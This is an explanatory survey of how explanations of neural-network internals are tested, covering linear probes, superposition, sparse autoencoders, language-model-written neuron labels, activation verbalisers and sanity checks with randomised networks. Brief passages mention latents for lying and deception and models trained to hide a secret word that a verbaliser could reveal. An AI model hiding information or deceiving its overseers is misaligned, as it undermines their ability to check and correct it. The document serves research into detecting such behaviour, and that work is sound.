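# Baselines and causal tests for judging explanations of neural network internals

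## What an explanation of a network's internals claims

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. In mechanistic interpretability, a part of this field, researchers study the intermediate results of the network's computation. They give explanations such as "this direction means French" or "these components copy a name from earlier in the sentence".

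There are no known correct answers to check such statements against, so researchers test them indirectly, mostly in two ways. They give a simpler method the same task (a baseline), and they edit the network as it runs to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts (a causal test, or intervention). What either test can settle depends on what the explanation claims and what kind of object the claim is about.

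### Activations, directions and probes

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to compute a score for every possible next token. For a particular input, the vector (list of numbers) it computes at each layer and token position is called an activation.

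Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these vectors build up. Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its value after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

x_ℓ = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here x_0 is the starting vector for the token, a_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and m_k is what that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The MLP transforms the vector at a single position, and people usually call its hidden units the language model's neurons. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

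The individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads or writes it to match, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature (a property of the input or of the coming output, such as "this text is about baseball") corresponds to a direction, and the length of the activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since networks also encode some things along curves or across several dimensions.

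The oldest way to find a direction starts from labels. To build a linear probe, a researcher might take a few hundred texts, half of them about baseball, record the activation x for each, and fit a vector w and a number b so that w·x + b is positive for the baseball texts and negative for the rest. Another method, difference-in-means, takes even less computation because it needs no fitting. Its direction is the average activation on the baseball texts minus the average on the others. If a probe works on new texts, the activation contains the information in a form that a simple formula can extract, but later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore class probing as correlational evidence.

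### Why single neurons mislead

Probes can find only the features someone thought to label. Examining what activates each neuron often fails to reveal the others, because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

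The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed it happening in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (rarely present), it represented more than two, using overlapping directions.

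Five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, can represent five features in two dimensions. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero (a function called ReLU does the second part) leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the threshold removes, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62 and survives. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse enough that such pairs are rarely active together.

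In wider networks the overlaps can be much smaller. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least roughly 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. For m = 2,304, that is about 0.02. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this geometry in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to predict how a model's error should fall as it gets wider. They found that four families of open language models fitted the prediction and showed strong superposition.

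That is decent evidence, but a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the error is ln 2 ≈ 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though no directions overlap. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

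### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, it should be possible to learn the stock from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The input x is an activation with n entries. The encoder maps x to z, which has many more entries, called latents, and a function f such as ReLU sets most of them to zero. The decoder then computes x̂, an approximation of x, by adding a constant to the sum of z_j d_j over the few active latents, where d_j is the direction for latent j, stored as column j of W_dec. With ReLU, latent j is active when a weighted sum of the entries of x passes a threshold, so it is a linear probe trained without labels.

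Training minimises, on average over a large number of activations,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a constant λ, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Unless it is constrained further, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the columns at length one or by including their length in the penalty. Newer designs often replace the penalty with a direct rule, such as keeping only the k largest latents.

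These dictionaries are large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of these latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Around 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. One of its live latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, though the SAE was trained only on text.

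The loss contains no labels and no term for the network's output. It rewards latents that reconstruct activations with only a few active at a time, so a low loss does not show that a latent means something to a human reader or does anything in the model. Bricken and colleagues point out that latents could in theory reflect only structure in the training text, with no relevance to how the network functions. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a proxy for what they want, interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

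Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations as it runs, usually by replacing an activation x with x + s·d for some direction d and strength s. The direction can come from an SAE, a probe or difference-in-means. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines steering as successful only if the wanted concept appears in the text and the text stays coherent.

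### Four claims about one latent

Suppose a researcher ranks texts by how strongly they activate some latent, and the top twenty are all about baseball. It is tempting to conclude a great deal from this. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, separate four kinds of claim and ask for different evidence for each. Applied to the baseball latent, they are:

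- Description: the latent responds to baseball.
- Prediction: it detects baseball text, so that its value could sort texts nobody has labelled yet.
- Mechanism: the model uses it to choose its answer. Given "Babe Ruth played professional", this latent is part of how the unedited network comes to score "baseball" above "football".
- Control: raising it makes the model talk about baseball.

The first two claims differ because a latent can be active only on baseball and still miss most of it. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active, so the description is a good one. Yet the latent was inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active. A baseball latent might likewise be inactive on box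 scores because another latent responds to them, which would make it a poor detector of baseball with an accurate label. Conversely, a latent that responds to every kind of sport will separate baseball articles from recipes perfectly, even though "responds to baseball" is the wrong description of it.

A latent can be a good detector without being part of the mechanism, because activations hold plenty of information that doesn't affect the next token. The baseball latent may track words like "inning" while the model gets from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball" by another route. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports anecdotally that some latents with a large effect on a probe's output did not have a similar effect on the text the model produced. This difference matters most for worrying features. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and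 deception, and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A latent that is part of the mechanism may also be a poor detector. One that fires only on famous players' surnames could be fully responsible for the Babe Ruth answer and still be useless for sorting articles.

There is direct evidence that latents useful for description are often not useful for control. Arad and colleagues gave latents in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores, both based on the twenty tokens that a latent's direction favours most when the model's output matrix is applied directly to it. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear among those twenty. The output score is the rise in probability, weighted by rank, of the highest-ranked of the twenty when the researchers amplify the latent on a neutral prompt. One latent for the word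 "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another latent, whose favoured tokens were forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair. Latents rarely scored high on both measures. In a random sample across layers, input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores were high in the last third. A researcher who picks the baseball latent by reading its top texts may well have picked one that cannot steer the model.

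Control without mechanism is the easiest combination to construct. The model scores each possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with a direction for that token. Add enough of the direction for "baseball" just before this step and the model will output "baseball" regardless of the prompt or its earlier computation. Subtler edits can also open a route from input to output that the network does not normally use. Conversely, a latent that is part of the mechanism can fail to control the output. The behavior may depend on several latents together, or the edit may move the activation so far from anything the network normally produces that the text becomes incoherent. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that identifying and causally validating a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control.

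### What a baseline and an intervention each add

A baseline tests whether the same result could be had without the method. If the claim is that the latent detects baseball, the baselines are a linear probe trained on the same labelled texts and a keyword search for "inning" and "shortstop". If the claim is that the latent controls whether the model talks about baseball, the baseline is a prompt asking it to do so. For a description of the latent, the baseline can be the same procedure without the learning. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts were random and stayed frozen or nearly frozen, and these reached an automated interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A score of 0.90 is therefore not strong evidence of learned features on its own.

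An intervention tests whether the network uses what the method found. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also held the latent at its highest observed value after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the continuation changed as the label implied. Since SAE training did not use the model's outputs, these results are independent evidence that the latent is tied to the network's function.

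Such an edit needs some care, because an SAE does not rebuild the activation exactly. Write x = x̂ + e, where e is the error. Swapping x for an edited reconstruction throws e away too, and any change in the output may come from that loss. The cleaner edit leaves e in place and moves only the chosen latent, from z_j to a new value z_j′:

x′ = x + (z_j′ − z_j) d_j

Neither check can replace the other. The baseball latent might sort articles better than every probe even if no later layer uses it, and only an intervention would reveal that. Alternatively, removing the latent might spoil the Babe Ruth answer as predicted, but so might removing a difference-in-means direction, which takes only a few dozen labelled texts and a subtraction to find. In that case, the latent would have passed its causal test, but the 73,728-latent dictionary it came from would have added nothing to the result.

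## Testing a written description of a neuron or latent

A dictionary of 73,728 latents is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels and grade them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe the usual way to produce a label:

1. Run the network over a large collection of text and record how active the latent is on each token.
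2. Pick a handful of texts, mainly those with the strongest activations, sometimes with a few from lower in the range.
3. Show them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "baseball".

To grade a description, researchers give it to a second model, which predicts the latent's activations on other texts. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score the descriptions this way. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), each score came from ten texts, five with top activations and five picked at random.

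### How a poor description gets a high score

Suppose a latent has the label "baseball", and someone checks it against a million short texts:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Text about baseball | 200 | 50 |
| Other text | 800 | 998,950 |

The latent is active on 1,000 texts. Of these, 200 are about baseball, and they include all the strongest activations. The other 800 are about auctions, elections and other things, and activate the latent more weakly. Precision is the share of the 250 baseball texts that activate the latent, 200/250 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the latent's active texts that are about baseball, 200/1,000 = 0.20, so the label misses four fifths of the texts that activate the latent.

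A ten-text score would almost certainly not reveal this. The five top texts are all about baseball, as predicted, and the chance that any of the five random texts is among the 1,000 active ones is about 0.5%. Prediction and activation therefore agree on all ten, and the correlation is close to 1. Across all million texts, the correlation between "about baseball" and "active" is only 0.40.

Low precision can go unnoticed in the same way. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but "2001" is so rare in random text that the description will usually get a perfect score.

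### One neuron, several meanings

The choice of text can mislead researchers before any scoring starts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on the dataset.

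In one experiment, pairs of annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were the top-activating ones for a neuron or direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

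The neurons did no better than the random directions, which serve as a null baseline. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that lie furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the cluster differs from one dataset to the next. Annotators' imagination also contributed. In another 11 of the 29 random sets, only one of the two annotators saw a pattern.

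The samples are small and come from one old model, but they show that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence for a label. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a related problem, that networks with randomised weights can reach automated scores similar to those of trained networks. Some of BERT's directions did have a stable meaning. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a consistent trend, with the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce.

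### Testing labels on texts chosen to expose errors

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions for both kinds of mistake. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list twenty words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. To find the opposite mistake, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the description.

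Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. For instance, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The descriptions did capture something about their neurons, since their average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. But the GPT-4 score did not help distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, although a weak correlation is partly to be expected when every score in the sample is above 0.8.

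Part of the trouble is that English descriptions can be vague. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the words "related to". Given the description "pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should be active on "lasagne", and so whether inactivity there counts as an error.

The same researchers also ran a causal test. Suppose a neuron represents years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". Replacing the neuron's value with its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Their actual tasks included unit conversion, verb tense and naming capitals. For each task, they swapped the values of a growing share of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose descriptions best matched the concept. They compared this with swapping random neurons and with swapping the neurons whose activations correlated best with the relevant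 words.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by correlation worked far better, with the top 20% of neurons in the first layer accounting for 80% of the effect. So some neurons did matter, but the descriptions did not help find them. However, no single neuron changed an answer, which suggests that neurons are the wrong unit to describe as much as it suggests that the descriptions are bad. Descriptions of SAE latents might do better, but they would have to pass the same test.

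### Descriptions based on a latent's effect on the output

All of these labels came from inputs alone, so there was no strong reason to expect them to predict a neuron's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to write descriptions based on outputs. VocabProj, which takes less compute, applies the model's output matrix directly to the latent's direction, as Arad and colleagues did, and shows the explainer the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange holds the latent at a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

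They then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they amplified the latent while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random latents. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

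Across four models, descriptions from top examples generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds of description usually worked best. One latent was active on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Both descriptions are correct, but together they identify a more specific topic, trade wars and bidding wars.

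Such cases are not rare. The researchers compared the input and output descriptions of 100 latents that passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one. The remaining 13% had descriptions with no clear relation.

Output descriptions also helped activate latents that had no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that a public database listed as dead and used the output descriptions and tokens to build prompts. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Many of these latents had therefore seemed dead only because the dataset lacked text that activated them.

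### Hard negatives

The input test is easy to pass because the sentences that should not activate the latent can be about anything. A latent that responds to every sport would pass with the label "baseball" if the other sentences were recipes. If they were about cricket and tennis, the label would correctly predict the latent's response only for the baseball half, which is no better than chance. Sentences like these, which nearly fit the description but should not activate the latent, are called hard negatives.

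Lamsiyah and colleagues count a description as strongly supported only if it survives hard negatives and counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones. They also cite a check for "descriptive collision", in which a description fits unrelated latents as well. One input-based description in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study began "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events", which could apply to many latents. Such a description might yield accurate predictions for a latent while giving little information specific to it.

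The claim determines which negatives are hard. If a latent supposedly represents the past tense, it should stay active when only the verb changes and stop activating when only the tense changes. If it supposedly represents the word "pitcher", it need not respond to a synonym.

### Models that put activations into words

Newer tools skip the search through examples. A verbaliser is a language model that receives an activation from the model under study (the target) and writes about it in ordinary English. Patchscopes, an early method, inserts the activation into a prompt and needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

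A verbaliser is a capable language model, and an activation contains much of the text that produced it. The verbaliser could therefore recover that text and answer correctly from its own knowledge, without revealing anything about what the target model computed. Several works, including *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), call this text inversion. The natural baseline is a model given the text but not the activation.

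*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) ran that baseline on six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, taken from earlier studies of verbalisers. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbaliser, average accuracy was 0.64 for LIT, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the same model given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Patchscopes scored lowest with both models even though it got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer.

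To check that text inversion was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then had Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method scored 0.82 on currencies, against 0.79 for LIT, and came close to LIT on most of the other questions. These benchmarks therefore cannot show that a verbaliser extracts anything beyond the input text.

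A fairer test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbaliser has not. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people, in three versions:

- Where the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time, and a model with only the text managed 36%.
- When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT fell to 3%.
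- When both the names and the attributes were invented, every method scored zero on every question.

They then reversed the arrangement, giving the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but LIT gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. It therefore attributed facts to the target that the target had never learned.

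This is strong evidence that the verbalisers used their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they ignored knowledge available in the activations, because the facts may have been hard to extract by any method. When Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to both models, a linear probe on the target's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38, about the same as LIT, on questions with up to ten possible answers.

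### Newer verbalisers and harder tests

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. One turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The models' reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

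Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A false statement can also identify the activation if the second model has learned which activations it goes with. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that as training went on, descriptions became less useful for dating a book or identifying the method behind a math answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found that descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

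They also tested descriptions causally. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line ended in a mouse rhyme. This links the description to the output, but adding a direction that contains "mouse" might promote the word whether or not the description is accurate. In a second experiment, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. Adding the resulting vector made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, which is harder to explain as promoting a word. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but argue that it could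 be a representation of the instructions rather than what the original study calls a belief.

These results don't show whether a reader of the text could do as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all five of their tests with known answers. Cases where the answer is not in the text give better evidence. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without saying it, and found that their question-answering verbaliser could reveal the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same prompt to models hiding "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbaliser, trained only on the original model, named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Text inversion cannot explain the different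 answers, because the prompt was identical for all three words.

The strength of the text-only model also matters. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of 32 phrasings of the questions, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Its activations evidently held information it could not report from reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so someone who only wants to know the writer's native language would do better to give Opus the essay.

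Questions about what a model would have done are different, because the text may not contain the answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Accuracy barely improved after early training or with better versions of the tool. They also cite a 2026 study in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

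## Comparison with randomised networks, labels and dictionaries

An explanation of a trained network is supposed to depend on something specific, such as the network's weights, the labels in a dataset or the directions in a dictionary. A researcher can test this by randomising the weights, labels or directions and repeating the analysis. If the score is just as high, it is no evidence for the explanation, because the method gives that score even when what the explanation depends on is missing.

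A high score is weak evidence that training produced the structure if random networks score that high almost as often. Suppose a score above 0.85 turns up in 90% of analyses of trained networks and 80% of analyses of random ones. Such a score raises the odds that training produced the structure by a factor of only 0.90/0.80 ≈ 1.1. A score that drops sharply under randomisation is better evidence, but it doesn't prove the explanation right, because it shows only that the score did not come from whatever the researcher left intact.

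### Saliency maps that ignore the network

An early, influential use of this test was on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation is a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through each ReLU.

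In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, progressively from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps at each step. The gradient maps changed, as they should, but the Guided Backpropagation maps did not change in any of the architectures and datasets, even when no learned weights remained.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly permuted labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training data but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and finding that the explanation stays the same, which would mean it explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

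The maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. People expect a classifier to use a bird's outline, so a picture of the outline seems like a good explanation.

The result was less clear for Integrated Gradients and a related method, which multiply a gradient by the pixel values. After several rounds of randomisation, the bird was still visible in their maps. The correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when the researchers ignored signs, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The image supplied the visible shape, while the network determined which pixels counted for or against the class. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that without the multiplication, every tested method that didn't modify the gradients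 themselves reacted to randomisation.

### Random labels for probes

A probe can also score well for the wrong reason, because it may learn the task on its own from labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

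They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, the results in percentage points were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the large MLP learns nonsense tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the MLP to ten hidden units lowers that accuracy by only 0.1 points and nearly quadruples its selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably increase selectivity.

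Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that performance on random tags comes entirely from the probe. If it did, the probe should be able to learn the tags from any representation. But a random tag is still a function of the word, and activations contain information about the word. The paper's own prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity could therefore come from the probe or from word information in the activations, and Barez and colleagues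 treat it as inconclusive.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the stricter control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random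 negative one.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Neither test had involved SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

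- Step 0: the model's saved weights from before training began.
- Fully re-randomised: every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the trained matrix.
- Re-randomised except for embeddings: the same, but with the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output left in place.
- Noise control: the trained model, with a fresh random vector for each token each time it occurs, so that no information about the text reaches the network.

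A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The paper gives detailed results for two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers. The 16 latents from the trained model have an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the 16 from the step-0 model. The SAEs' reconstruction quality was also broadly similar across versions, apart from the noise control.

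Descriptions of a random network's latents are often correct. One latent in a fully re-randomised model was active only on the word "vegetables", and its description identified the word and scored 0.96. Random weights still turn the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that token. The score is therefore good evidence that the description is correct, but not that the network learned anything.

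Some wrong descriptions still scored well. Another latent in a re-randomised model was active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir", but the explainer described it as "polite expressions of gratitude" and the description scored 0.95. The explainer also missed a specific pattern in the trained model, where a latent was active on parts of the company name Procter & Gamble. Its description mentioned only short fragments of words and scored lower, at 0.71.

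The trained networks differed from the randomised ones in how many different tokens a latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is zero if a latent is active on a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Among the latents shown in detail, average entropy in the two earliest layers was 0.10 for the trained model and 0.11 for the step-0 model. In the two latest layers, it was 0.52 and 0.07 respectively.

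These broader latents are harder to describe. In the two latest layers, the trained model's latents scored 0.71 on average and the step-0 model's scored 0.92. Four latents each are too few to establish a difference, but the direction is consistent with randomised networks, where scores fell as entropy rose. Only trained networks had latents that combined high entropy with high scores, such as one active on the beginnings of surnames like Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and an average score hides these among the single-token latents.

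The result also depends on model size. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding, cited by Heap and colleagues, that automated scores could distinguish trained from random networks with a single layer. The data may also matter. An earlier study of networks trained to play chess found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones.

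Heap and colleagues consider two reasons why random networks yield sparse latents. The structure may already be in the text. If an input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz with most entries of z at zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The feature directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Alternatively, random networks may create sparsity themselves. In a toy experiment, a random two-layer network made even Gaussian noise appear sparser when analysed with an SAE. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. They also stress that SAEs may still capture more in trained networks than in random ones, even if the average score does not show it.

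### Known features and frozen dictionaries

Results from random networks leave some doubt about what SAEs do with trained ones, because a random network is a strange thing to explain. To address this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and also randomised parts of the SAE while leaving the language model unchanged.

The synthetic activations were sums of features from a set of 3,200, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common.

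An SAE can miss more than 90% of the features and still explain most of the variance, because some features occur much more often than others. Suppose the second most common feature occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The 288 most common features, or 9% of the 3,200, then account for about 72% of all occurrences. If features are rare and equally strong when present, these 288 account for roughly the same share of the variance.

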